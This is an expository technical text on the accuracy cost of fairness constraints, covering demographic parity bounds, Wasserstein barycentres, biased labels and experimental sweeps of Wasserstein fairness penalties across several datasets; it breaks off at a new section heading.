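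Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general rule. Under demographic parity,

$$\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B\ge\left|\text{base rate}_A-\text{base rate}_B\right|$$

where each error is the share of wrong predictions in that group. Each wrong prediction changes the number of predicted high earners by one, so a group's predicted rate can differ from its base rate by no more than its error rate. If both groups have the same predicted rate r, the errors add up to at least |0.3 − r| + |r − 0.1|, which is never below 0.2.

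| Predicted rate in both groups | Least error, men | Least error, women | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% | 40 points |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20 points |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 40 points |

At least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more, which is half the difference in base rates. A network that could identify every high earner would reach this bound, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

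In the version of Adult that Zhao and Gordon used, the base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under parity the two error rates must add up to at least 19.7 points. This is a lower bound on total error, not on the accuracy lost to parity. The network they trained in 2019 with no fairness term had error rates of about 19.5% for men and 8.0% for women, a total of 27.5 points, which is already above the bound. The bound alone therefore does not prove that parity reduces accuracy on Adult.

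### Regression and the distance between outcomes

Zhao extends the bound to numerical outcomes such as salaries or grades. Let e be a group's mean absolute error if p = 1, or its root mean squared error if p = 2. Under demographic parity,

$$e_A+e_B\ge W_p(Y_A,Y_B)$$

where Y_A and Y_B are the distributions of the groups' true outcomes. The proof has three steps.

1. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so moving one group's outcomes directly onto the other's never costs more than going by way of the predictions h:

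$$W_p(Y_A,Y_B)\le W_p(Y_A,h_A)+W_p(h_A,h_B)+W_p(h_B,Y_B)$$

2. Under parity both groups' predictions have the same distribution, so the middle term is zero.
3. Matching each person's outcome with that person's own prediction is one possible transport plan, and its cost is the group's error. The cheapest plan costs no more, so the first and last terms are at most e_A and e_B.

For yes-or-no outcomes, W1 is the difference in base rates, and the result reduces to the bound for classification. For other outcomes, W1 can be positive even when the groups have equal means. If group A's outcomes are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and group B's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, both means are 0.5 but W1 is 0.2, so the two groups' mean absolute errors must add up to at least 0.2.

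Zhao gives a Gaussian example in which the two groups' errors add up to exactly the bound. The features x have the same standard Gaussian distribution in both groups, so any predictor that sees only x satisfies parity. The outcome is w·x − 1 in group A and w·x + 1 in group B, where w is a fixed vector of length 1. The outcomes therefore follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread and means −1 and 1, so W2 is 2. Predicting w·x is wrong by exactly 1 for everyone, so the two errors add up to 2. No predictor that sees only x can do better, because people with the same x have outcomes 2 apart depending on their group.

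### Approximate parity and noisy outcomes

In practice parity is rarely exact, and even the best predictor makes errors. Let δ be the Wasserstein distance that remains between the groups' predictions. Let f* be the best predictor for each group without a fairness requirement, and e* its error, which measures the noise in the outcomes. Zhao proves that

$$(e_A-e_A^*)+(e_B-e_B^*)\ge W_p(f_A^*,f_B^*)-2(e_A^*+e_B^*)-\delta$$

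The left side is the error beyond the unavoidable error from noise. The bound becomes trivial once twice the total noise plus δ reaches the distance between the groups' best predictions.

The bound can be zero even when outcomes are fairly predictable. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the Gaussian example. The features still explain 80% of the variation within each group, and the best predictions for the two groups are still 2 apart. But the noise terms add up to 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2, so the bound is zero even for exact parity. In fact, exact parity reduces accuracy substantially. The best fair predictor is still w·x, and its error in each group is √1.25, or about 1.12, compared with 0.5 for the best unrestricted predictor. The excess errors in the two groups add up to 1.24.

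The bound is weak partly because the proof goes through f*. Applying the three-step argument directly to noisy outcomes gives e_A + e_B ≥ W_p(Y_A, Y_B) − δ. Subtracting the noise once instead of twice then gives a bound of 2 − 1 = 1 on the excess in this example.

The same argument shows what a Wasserstein penalty on representations can force. For a head with Lipschitz constant K, δ is at most K times W1 between the representations, so for mean absolute error

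$$e_A+e_B\ge W_1(Y_A,Y_B)-K\,W_1(\mu_A,\mu_B)$$

With base rates of 30% and 10%, K = 1, and a distance of 0.05 between representations, the errors must add up to at least 0.15. A larger K weakens the bound.

For yes-or-no decisions, Zhao and Gordon prove that the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the demographic parity gap. In the same example, a network with a 5-point gap has error rates that add up to at least 15 points. Their second bound subtracts the total variation between the groups' representations instead, and it holds for every head. It is trivial once that total variation reaches the difference in base rates.

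### The exact cost in regression

For squared error, the cost of parity has an exact formula if the predictor may use the person's group as an input. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, found it independently:

$$\min_{g\text{ fair}}\mathbb{E}\left[(f^*-g)^2\right]=\min_{\nu}\sum_a p_a\,W_2^2(\mu_a,\nu)$$

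Here f* is the best prediction from a person's features and group, μₐ is the distribution of f* in group a, and pₐ is group a's share of the population. The distribution ν that minimises the right side is a barycentre like the one Jiang and colleagues used, but with squared W2 instead of W1.

A fair predictor must give every group the same distribution of predictions, ν. Within group a, its average squared distance from f* is at least the squared W2 distance between μₐ and ν. Moving each prediction along the optimal transport plan achieves that minimum. Zero-mean noise adds the same amount to every predictor's squared error, so it doesn't affect the comparison. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) splits the smallest possible squared error under parity into unavoidable noise and the weighted average of the squared W2 distances from each μₐ to their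 barycentre.

The best fair predictor keeps each person's rank within their group. For each person, it takes the prediction at their percentile in every group and averages these, weighted by group size. Suppose 75% of a workforce are men. A woman at the 80th percentile among women has a predicted salary of $40,000, and a man at the 80th percentile among men has one of $48,000. The fair predictor assigns both 0.75 × 48,000 + 0.25 × 40,000 = $46,000. Chzhen and colleagues point out that paying such a pair now costs $92,000 instead of $88,000. But there are three men for every woman, so the average salary across the workforce stays the same.

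With two groups in shares p and 1 − p, the smallest possible increase in mean squared error is p(1 − p)W2². If one group makes up a quarter of the population and the salary gap is $8,000 at every percentile, the root mean squared change in predictions is about $3,460. In the noisy Gaussian example with equal groups, the formula gives ¼ × 2² = 1, which matches the rise in mean squared error from 0.25 to 1.25.

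The formula requires each group's predictions to have a density, so many people cannot share exactly the same prediction. It also depends on squared error, whereas Zhao's bound covers other error measures and predictors that cannot use the group. Zhao argues informally that these predictors lose less accuracy under parity because they were less accurate to begin with. The Gaussian example fits that argument, since a predictor without access to the group already satisfies parity there and loses no accuracy. The argument is less secure in general, because Zhao's proof compares a lower bound on the accuracy lost by predictors without the group with the exact amount lost by predictors that use it. The true losses could therefore be in the opposite order.

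*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) applies the barycentre to the stricter requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group among people of equal underlying ability. The best predictor ranks a student only against students of the same group and ability, then averages across groups as before. In the paper's model, ability has the same distribution in every group, so meeting this requirement also achieves demographic parity and loses at least as much accuracy as demographic parity alone. The method also assumes that ability can be recovered from the data.

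### The exact cost in classification

The regression formula does not carry over directly to yes-or-no decisions. As Le Gouic and colleagues explain, it would compare the error rate of a fair classifier with the squared error of the best probabilities, not with the error rate of the best classifier. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, solved the problem for any number of groups and outcomes. The smallest error rate under exact parity is

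$$\min_q\sum_a\frac{p_a}{2}W_1(\mu_a,q)$$

Now μₐ is the distribution, within group a, of people's true probabilities of each outcome, and q assigns everyone a definite outcome. The distance between two lists of probabilities is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. With only two outcomes, the solution is to choose one rate of favourable decisions for every group. Each group's favourable decisions go to the people most likely to have a positive outcome, with ties broken at random.

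Suppose people's features reveal only whether they have an 80% or a 10% chance of a high income.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of a high income | 30 | 10 |
| 10% chance of a high income | 70 | 90 |

The most accurate classifier predicts a high income for everyone in the first row. It is wrong for 13% of men and 11% of women, but its parity gap is 20 points. There are two ways to close the gap completely:

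- Predict low incomes for 20 of the men with an 80% chance. The expected number of errors rises by 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 12.
- Predict high incomes for 20 of the women with a 10% chance. The expected number of errors rises by 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16.

Mixing the two gives a result in between. With groups of equal size, the first is best, and the overall error rate rises from 12% to 18%. The two groups' error rates then add up to 36 points, far above the 14-point minimum set by the difference in base rates, because most of the errors come from noise.

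Xian and colleagues turned the formula into a method for adjusting a trained model's scores. When the score distributions are known, the adjusted classifier satisfies parity even if the scores are inaccurate, but inaccurate scores may cause it to make more errors than the minimum. For two outcomes, the extra error rate is at most twice the average error in the predicted probabilities.

### Costs that fall on a small group

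The more accurate option changes if 80% of the population are men. Lowering the men's rate would add 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 points to the overall error rate, while raising the women's rate would add 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 points. The most accurate fair classifier therefore changes only the women's predictions. Overall error rises from 12.6% to 15.8%, but the women's error rate rises from 11% to 27%. If the decision is a loan, the extra errors are loans to women who are unlikely to repay them.

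Zhao's bound for the whole population has the same weakness. Under this bound, overall error is at least the smaller group's share of the population times the distance between the groups' outcomes. If a group makes up 1% of the population and the base rates differ by 20 points, the bound is only 0.2 points, even though the small group's error rate may be 20%.

In regression, the barycentre lies closer to the larger group. If one group is 90% of the population, the smaller group's predictions move nine times as far as the larger group's, and its mean squared error rises 81 times as much.

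Zhao recommends the balanced error rate, the plain average of the two groups' error rates, and trained the heads in his own experiment on a balanced loss. Equal weighting makes a loss of accuracy in the small group visible, but it also changes which group gets the extra errors. In the classification example, the best choice under equal weighting is to lower the men's rate, so all the extra errors are among men. Neither weighting is neutral, and reporting both groups' error rates shows the effect of each.

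### When parity costs nothing

In regression with the group as an input, parity is free exactly when the best predictions already have the same distribution in every group. In classification without noise, it is free exactly when the base rates are equal. Xian and colleagues show that this second rule fails once outcomes are noisy, in both directions:

- Equal base rates can still leave a cost. Suppose half of group A have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and half have a 10% chance, while three quarters of group B have a 60% chance and the rest have a 20% chance. Both base rates are 50%, but the most accurate classifier favours half of A and three quarters of B.
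- Parity can be free when base rates differ. If half of group B have a 70% chance and half have a 10% chance, its base rate is 40%, but the most accurate classifier now favours half of each group.

The second case depends on how the organisation weighs the two kinds of error. If it selects only people with at least an 80% chance of success, half of group A qualifies and nobody in group B does. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for "ideal" distributions, on which the best classifier is fair however the two kinds of error are weighed.

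For a single feature with a Gaussian distribution within each combination of group and outcome, a distribution is ideal for equal true positive rates exactly when the groups match in three ways. They must have the same base rate, the same ratio of the spread among people with positive outcomes to the spread among the rest, and the same difference between the two outcomes' means, measured in standard deviations. These conditions also guarantee demographic parity and equalised odds.

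The best classifier can treat two groups equally even when their scores are distributed differently. Suppose half of each group succeed on a course. In group A, successful students average 60 on an entry test and the others average 40, both with a standard deviation of 10. In group B, the averages are 50 and 40, both with a standard deviation of 5. The averages are two standard deviations apart in each group, so the best classifier treats the groups equally, but it needs a cutoff of 50 for group A and 45 for group B. A penalty that pushes the raw score distributions together would remove differences that do no harm here.

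### When the recorded labels are biased

All these bounds measure accuracy against the labels in the data. If those labels are biased, a model that matches them less closely may predict the true outcomes more accurately. Blum and Stangl (2019) analyse this case in *Recovering from Biased Data*. In their model, the best classifier on the true data gives positive predictions to the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both, but the training data mislabel some of group B's positive outcomes as negative or leave them out.

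Suppose 300 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. Half of each group have strong applications. Of the strong applicants, 80% are suitable, compared with 20% of the rest. A biased manager recorded half of B's suitable applicants as unsuitable, so only 20 of B's 50 strong applicants are recorded as suitable. A model trained on these records in the ordinary way learns to reject everyone in B.

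| Classifier | Error against the records | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts A's strong applicants and nobody from B | 21.25% | 27.5% |
| Accepts strong applicants from both groups | 23.75% | 20% |

The second classifier accepts half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity, and it makes fewer errors against the records than any other classifier that does. Requiring parity appears to lower accuracy by 2.5 points when measured against the records, but it raises true accuracy by 7.5 points. This is consistent with Zhao and Gordon. The recorded base rates are 50% and 25%, but the true rates are both 50%, so parity need not reduce true accuracy.

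Blum and Stangl's main theorem concerns a different requirement, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, training under this requirement recovers that classifier no matter how many of B's positive outcomes are missing or mislabelled, as long as some remain. Rejecting everyone in B would require rejecting everyone in A as well, which would reduce accuracy too much in the larger group.

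Demographic parity is less reliable. Suppose half of each group are suitable and a classifier can identify them perfectly, but half of B's suitable applicants are missing from the data. Only a third of B's remaining applicants are suitable, so requiring parity on the training data rules out the correct classifier. Blum and Stangl write that parity has similar limits when labels are wrong. In their model, however, changing labels doesn't change anyone's features, so the correct classifier still satisfies parity, as in the job example. Equalised odds, by contrast, allows the correct classifier when people are missing but rules it out when labels are wrong, because B's mislabelled applicants count as false positives.

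Without a constraint, giving triple weight to B's recorded positives would correct the job example too, but choosing that weight requires knowing what kind of bias is present. Blum and Stangl show that such reweighting can fail when the data has both missing people and wrong labels, while an equal opportunity constraint still works.

Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result for equal opportunity to arbitrary data distributions and families of classifiers, provided that the most accurate classifier on the true data is robust and already fair. Justifying that condition requires evidence from outside the training data, because biased records and a real difference in outcomes can produce the same labels. Blum and Stangl give the example of offences that groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest them at very different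 rates. A survey of offending could justify assuming equal base rates, but parity would appear to reduce accuracy if it were judged by arrest records alone.

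## Measured accuracy and fairness as the weight rises

A network trained with a Wasserstein penalty may lose far more accuracy than the theoretical minimum. To measure how much it actually loses, researchers train the same network at several values of the penalty weight λ and record how accuracy and the gaps between groups change.

### Law students' grades

In 2021 Zhao ran such a sweep on the Law School dataset, which has records of 1,823 law students. Zhao trained five networks at each weight to predict the students' undergraduate grade averages, with gender as the protected attribute. The critic had one hidden layer of 10 units and compared the groups' representations in the network's last hidden layer. In the table, the parity gap is the largest gap at any threshold, and the last column is the difference between the groups' errors.

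| λ | Error | Parity gap | Difference in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.034 ± 0.005 | 0.296 ± 0.044 | 0.011 ± 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 ± 0.004 | 0.222 ± 0.037 | 0.011 ± 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.030 ± 0.000 | 0.116 ± 0.032 | 0.011 ± 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.034 ± 0.002 | 0.084 ± 0.073 | 0.008 ± 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.035 ± 0.001 | 0.048 ± 0.059 | 0.006 ± 0.000 |

The average parity gap fell by more than 80% while the error barely changed. At λ = 1 the error was lower than with no penalty. Zhao suggests that this improvement came from clipping the head's weights, which limits overfitting. The fairness guarantee depends on this clipping, but the first row differs from the others in both the clipping and the penalty. A run with a clipped head and no penalty would have separated their effects.

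The critic's clipping range also changed, because Zhao set it equal to λ. The critic's weights could reach only ±0.1 in the second row but ±10 in the last. This critic has two layers of weights, so a range 100 times as wide allows a gap 10,000 times as large. Since λ is also 100 times as large, the penalty can be up to a million times as strong in the last row as in the second.

The runs at high weights varied widely. If the ± figures are standard deviations, at least one of the five networks at λ = 10 had a parity gap above 0.10. The average gap of 0.048 is also suspiciously low, because in a test set of about 365 students, two groups with identical score distributions would typically show a gap of about 0.09 by chance. Some networks may have given nearly everyone the same score, which makes the gap zero. The error of a constant prediction would help to settle this, but the results don't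 include it.

### Digits, incomes and faces

Risser and colleagues tested their score penalty on data they had biased themselves. They took 20,000 training images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and trained networks to tell high digits (5 to 9) from low ones (0 to 4). They turned a random half of the images upside down to form the disadvantaged group. They labelled 65% of the upside-down 7s in the training data as low digits, but left the test labels correct.

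Nine networks were trained at each of six values of the penalty weight λ, from 0 to 0.000025. The disparate impact ratio rose with λ up to 0.00002, and above that value the networks began to lose accuracy. The table compares two of the networks on the test images.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, upside-down images | 92% | 93% |
| Accuracy, upright images | 96% | 95% |
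| True positive rate, upside-down images | 83% | 91% |
| True positive rate, upright images | 96% | 93% |

The mislabelled 7s made up about 13% of the upside-down high digits. Without the penalty, the network learned the wrong labels too, reaching 100% accuracy on the training data. Its true positive rate on the test images was 13 points lower for upside-down digits than for upright ones. With the penalty, the network fitted the training labels less closely and correctly classified most of the digits it would otherwise have missed. Blum and Stangl analysed this situation, in which the labels are biased and equal treatment does not reduce accuracy on the true labels. In a second version, Risser and colleagues mislabelled the upside-down high digits that looked most like low ones, and again the ratio rose with no loss of accuracy.

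Results on real data were less favourable. On the Adult dataset, Risser and colleagues reported results for one weight, which their program adjusted during training, and one split of the data. They compared their method with logistic regression under a W1 penalty and with an older method that constrains false negatives.

| | Accuracy | Disparate impact ratio | True positive rate, men / women | False positive rate, men / women |
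|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 82% | 0.37 | 73% / 64% | 20% / 5% |
| Network, squared W2 penalty | 78% | 0.68 | 85% / 83% | 25% / 20% |
| Logistic regression, W1 penalty | 65% | 0.94 | 85% / 86% | 40% / 44% |
| Constraint on false negatives | 79% | 0.64 | 42% / 43% | 10% / 7% |

The models in the second and fourth rows have similar accuracy and similar ratios but make very different mistakes. The penalised network found most of the high earners but wrongly labelled many other people as high earners, while the constrained model missed more than half of the high earners.

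The penalty also looks more effective when measured by the ratio than by the parity gap. In Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women earn a high income. Given these base rates, the rates in the table imply that the penalty raised the share predicted to earn a high income from roughly 36% to 44% for men and from 12% to 27% for women. The ratio nearly doubled, but the parity gap fell only from about 25 points to about 17.

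The largest test used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The network predicted whether labellers had considered a person attractive, and the groups were "young" and "not young". Risser and colleagues increased the weight λ from 0 to 0.01. They could raise the disparate impact ratio to about 0.6 with little loss of accuracy, but raising it above 0.8 caused a large loss.

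Above λ = 0.005 the results became erratic. Some networks performed much like those at 0.0045. Others had a ratio above 0.8 but a mean squared error above 0.2, compared with 0.25 for a constant score of 0.5. A third group was just as inaccurate and had a ratio of only about 0.3. Averaging these runs would give figures that match none of the three groups. The variant that aligns squared errors instead of scores became unstable only above about 0.0085.

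Risser and colleagues also looked at the photographs whose scores changed most under the error variant. The scores rose for people with glasses or darker tans and fell for women with very pale skin and no glasses. Glasses were 4.7 times as common among older people in the data, and pale skin was 1.8 times as common among younger people. The network had apparently offset the effect of age by raising or lowering scores for features associated with it. This fits the overall pattern in the data, but it means a young person with glasses benefits from a correction meant for older people.

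### Text classification with a frozen group network

Leteno and colleagues ran a more controlled sweep in 2025, with a penalty on internal vectors. They used two text datasets. Bios has about 400,000 short biographies from the web, and the task is to predict which of 28 occupations each person has, with gender as the protected attribute. Moji contains the tweets in two dialects of American English. Training works as follows:

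1. A pretrained language model turns each text into a vector. For Bios, this is BERT, a 2018 model that outputs 768 numbers. Its parameters stay fixed.
2. A small network with two hidden layers of 300 units learns to predict the group from these vectors. The researchers then freeze it.
3. A task network of the same shape learns to predict the occupation or sentiment.
4. The critic receives the last hidden vectors of both networks, in pairs from the same text and pairs from different texts.
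5. The task network learns to lower its task loss plus λ times the critic's gap.

After training, only the task network remains, so people can use it without knowing anyone's group. The group network also needs few labels, reaching 99% accuracy on Bios after training on 1% of the biographies.

The group labels can come from other data. Leteno and colleagues trained the group network on 8,640 artificial sentences, and it still identified gender in the biographies with 98.1% accuracy. The final results were almost the same as before. In a harder test, they trained it on 2,700 generated descriptions of people from which they had removed gendered words. Its accuracy on the biographies averaged only 75.3% and varied greatly between runs. Adding a second Wasserstein critic, which pulled the vectors of the descriptions and biographies together, raised accuracy to 98.0%.

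The results depend heavily on which vectors the penalty uses. When Leteno and colleagues replaced the group network's vector with its final guess about the group, the gap in true positive rates on Moji rose from 8.6 to 35.0 points. The vector contains more detail than the guess, such as how strongly a text suggests each group. When they applied the penalty to the two networks' outputs instead of their last hidden layers, leakage on Moji fell from the usual 86.9% to 64.5%, but the gap was 29.8 points.

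### Comparison with other methods for text

The next table gives balanced accuracy, the gap between the groups' true positive rates, and leakage, all in percent or percentage points. The gap is a root mean square across the occupations or sentiments. In three of the methods, the language model was also trainable.

| | Moji: accuracy | Gap | Leakage | Bios: accuracy | Gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
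| No penalty | 72.3 | 38.8 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 14.9 | 98.0 |
| Wasserstein penalty | 75.2 | 8.6 | 86.9 | 82.4 | 11.0 | 96.5 |
| Several adversaries | 74.5 | 18.5 | – | 81.1 | 12.7 | – |
| Several adversaries, trainable language model | 75.6 | 9.6 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 9.4 | 88.6 |
| FairBatch, trainable language model | 75.1 | 9.4 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 10.5 | 98.0 |
| Gate with balanced data, trainable language model | 76.2 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 9.6 | 100.0 |
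| Con, parity version | 75.8 | 11.9 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 15.7 | 76.3 |

FairBatch changes how often each group appears in training batches. Gate with balanced data resamples the training set, and Con trains the representation by contrasting pairs of texts.

On Moji, the Wasserstein penalty gave the smallest gap, but its lead over the three methods with trainable language models was not statistically significant. Those methods change far more parameters. On Bios, the penalty ranked fifth of twelve methods on a combined measure of accuracy and fairness. Leteno and colleagues took most of the other methods' results from earlier papers with the same software, data splits and random seeds, but with their own procedures for choosing settings.

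They repeated the Bios experiment with vectors from SFR-Embedding-2_R, a newer model that led a ranking of text-embedding models in July 2024. This time they tuned all the methods themselves.

| | Accuracy | Gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.5 | 13.9 | 97.9 |
| Wasserstein penalty | 85.2 | 10.0 | 97.8 |
| Several adversaries | 84.8 | 9.7 | 89.1 |
| Several adversaries, balanced data | 84.3 | 8.6 | 86.2 |
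| Gate with balanced data | 84.4 | 7.3 | 99.9 |

Of the methods that reduced the gap, the penalty lost the least accuracy but also reduced the gap least. It is a reasonable choice if half a point of accuracy matters more than two or three points of the gap. Otherwise, resampling the data is a better choice because it reduced the gap more and needs no critic, although it needs group labels for the training data.

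### The sweep on biographies and tweets

Leteno and colleagues used λ = 1 for these comparisons. They also trained five networks at each of several other weights. The first row below is the no-penalty network from the comparison above.

| λ | Bios: accuracy | Gap | Leakage | Moji: accuracy | Gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.3 ± 0.2 | 14.9 ± 0.8 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 72.3 ± 0.5 | 38.8 ± 1.4 | 87.9 ± 3.3 |
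| 0.1 | 82.8 ± 0.1 | 12.8 ± 0.4 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 0.7 | 0.5 ± 1.1 | 85.7 ± 0.1 |
| 1 | 82.4 ± 0.1 | 11.0 ± 0.3 | 96.7 ± 0.5 | 75.2 ± 0.1 | 8.6 ± 0.3 | 86.9 ± 0.2 |
| 5 | 81.8 ± 0.2 | 11.1 ± 0.2 | 91.8 ± 1.4 | 71.4 ± 0.5 | 6.3 ± 0.4 | 81.1 ± 0.5 |
| 10 | 81.6 ± 0.2 | 11.4 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 0.8 | 70.1 ± 0.6 | 7.3 ± 0.4 | 82.5 ± 0.8 |
| 100 | 81.2 ± 0.4 | 12.1 ± 0.4 | 77.7 ± 1.7 | 67.9 ± 1.4 | 5.3 ± 1.1 | 83.0 ± 0.5 |

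On Bios, almost all the reduction in the true positive rate gap came by λ = 1. Raising λ from 1 to 100 cut leakage by 19 points and accuracy by 1.2 points, but the gap grew slightly. Someone who wants to hide gender from later users of the vectors might accept that loss of accuracy, but the increase would not help someone who wants more equal true positive rates.

On Moji, higher weights reduced the gap further, but with a much larger loss of accuracy. Raising λ from 1 to 5 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and reduced the gap by 2.3 points. Leakage fell at first and then rose a little.

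The Moji result at λ = 0.1 comes from a network that is almost perfectly fair but has learned nothing. It had barely begun training, so its accuracy is about 50%, no better than guessing, and its true positive rates are almost the same for both groups. Leteno and colleagues kept the version of each network that was closest to an ideal point, which combines the best accuracy with the smallest gap. With such a weak penalty, the trained network reached 73.0% accuracy but had a gap of 31.5 points, which put it farther from the ideal point than the untrained one.

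Which network the rule picks depends on the ideal point. If the ideal point combines this run's best figures, 73.0% accuracy and a gap of 0.5 points, the untrained network is 22.6 away and the trained one is 31.0 away, so the rule picks the untrained network. The distances that Leteno and colleagues published for the Moji sweep match a different ideal point, with 76.2% accuracy and a gap of 8.6 points. The trained network is closer to that point, at a distance of 23 compared with 27 for the untrained one. With that ideal point, the rule also penalizes gaps smaller than 8.6 points.

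### A penalty on boosted trees

For tabular data such as Adult, many organisations use gradient-boosted trees instead of neural networks. These models add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. *OT-FairBoost*, from July 2026, adds squared W2 between the groups' scores to the loss of LightGBM, a popular program for training such models. Boosted trees have no representation to align, so the results concern only scores.

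Fitting each new tree requires the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to every person's score. The penalty's first derivative comes from sorting the scores, as it does for any model, and its second derivative is 2/n for someone in a group of n people. Trees give everyone in the same leaf the same value, so many scores are tied. Moving a tied score up changes the matching differently from moving it down, so the first derivative has two possible values. The method uses the value for an upward move, since the two become nearly equal in large datasets.

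The main tests used census income data for 34,003 people in Tennessee, taken from the collection that Ding and colleagues assembled to replace the Adult dataset. Each method was run with 100 random settings and five splits of the data. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the scores pick out high earners (100 is perfect), and the gap between men and women in percentage points.

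| | Area, parity test | Parity gap | Area, equalised odds test | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.3 ± 0.9 | 18.5 ± 0.6 | 77.3 ± 0.9 | 22.7 ± 2.0 |
| Squared W2 penalty | 75.6 ± 1.1 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 77.4 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 2.7 |
| Reductions, grid search | 74.2 ± 0.6 | 0.9 ± 0.8 | 77.1 ± 1.0 | 22.2 ± 3.1 |
| FairGBM | – | – | 76.2 ± 0.7 | 9.2 ± 2.2 |
| Barycentre adjustment after training | 74.3 ± 1.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | – | – |

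The reductions method, from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turns the fairness requirement into a series of reweighted training problems. FairGBM is another method for boosted trees. The last row is the adjustment of Le Gouic and colleagues, which requires knowing each person's group at decision time.

The penalty succeeded most clearly on equalised odds, where it removed most of the gap with no measurable loss of accuracy. Its lead on demographic parity is less certain. Methods were ranked by a score that gives accuracy three times the weight of fairness, and the penalty scored 81.4 ± 0.9 against 80.7 ± 0.7 for the barycentre adjustment. With equal weights, the two would be nearly equal.

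Moving towards parity reduced accuracy much more when the task was to predict crime rates in 1,994 US communities. The communities were grouped by whether their share of Black residents was above or below a cutoff. The penalty reduced the largest parity gap at any threshold from 67.0 to 9.7 points, but the mean absolute error rose from 9.0 to 13.3. The barycentre adjustment had a smaller gap of 5.9 points and a higher error of 14.0.

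A test on more than a million records of job advertisements showed the same pattern as Adult. With λ = 10, the disparate impact ratio rose from 0.81 to 0.94, while the parity gap only fell from 1.35 to 1.30 points. Together, these figures imply that the model predicted the favourable outcome far more often, with the two groups' rates rising from about 7% and 6% to about 23% and 22%. Training time increased from 12 to 243 seconds.

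*OT-FairBoost* also includes a sweep of λ with all other settings fixed. As λ rose, the parity gap fell steadily and accuracy declined slightly, without the erratic results that Risser and colleagues saw on photographs. The two studies' data and models differ too much to show whether the better derivatives or the easier task explains the steadier results.

### Why weights from different papers do not compare

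Useful values of λ in these experiments range from 0.00002 for the digits to 10 for the law students, and Feng and colleagues used 1,000 in their test on race. These numbers say almost nothing about which penalty was stronger, because λ multiplies quantities on different scales:

- **Units.** If one encoder's numbers are a tenth the size of another's, the same pressure requires a λ 10 times as large with W1 and 100 times as large with squared W2.
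- **The critic's clipping range.** With two layers of weights, a range 10 times as wide allows a gap 100 times as large. Leteno and colleagues tried ranges of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which can change the penalty's strength by a factor of 10,000. Their values of λ, from 0.1 to 100, change it by a factor of only 1,000.
- **Sums and averages.** Risser and colleagues average the task loss over people, while the formula in *OT-FairBoost* adds it up. If one program sums the loss over a batch of 128 people and another averages it, the first needs a λ 128 times as large.
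- **The task loss.** A squared error of 0.03 and a log-loss of 0.5 produce gradients of different sizes.

λ is more meaningful when multiplied by the size of the penalty's gradient and divided by the size of the task's gradient. The rule of Risser and colleagues sets this ratio to between 0.1 and 1. If the task's average gradient is 0.02 and the penalty's is 4, λ should start between 0.0005 and 0.005. The gradient of squared W2 shrinks as the groups move together, so the ratio changes during training. A sweep over λ is still needed, and the rule gives a starting point for it.

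### Tracing a frontier

Methods can be compared by the results they achieve, whatever their λ. Plotting accuracy against the gap for each trained network gives a cloud of points, and the frontier consists of the points that no other point beats on both measures. The problems in the experiments above suggest how to trace it:

1. Keep everything except λ fixed, including the critic's clipping range and any limit on the head, and apply the same limits at λ = 0.
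2. Choose weights that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, starting from the gradient ratio. Continue until accuracy collapses.
3. Train several networks at each weight and show each one. An average hides runs that split into good and useless networks.
4. Give every method the same number of settings to try.
5. Use separate validation data to choose which networks to keep, and measure the final results on test data only once.

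Limiting the gap is a safer way to choose λ than minimizing the distance from an ideal point. In the Moji sweep, the most accurate network with a gap of at most 10 points has λ = 1 and 75.2% accuracy. With a limit of 7 points, the choice is λ = 5, with 71.4% accuracy. The untrained network meets both limits but is not chosen because it is less accurate.

The plot also needs a trivial baseline, because anyone can narrow a parity gap by ignoring the network for a random share of people and giving them all the same decision. On Adult, Risser and colleagues' network with no penalty had 82% accuracy and a gap of about 25 points. Predicting a low income for everyone is right about 75% of the time, so doing this for a random third of people would reduce the gap to about 17 points and accuracy to about 80%. The penalised network had about the same gap and 78% accuracy. Its advantage is a better disparate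 impact ratio, which the baseline would leave at 0.37.

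## Errors in estimating the distance

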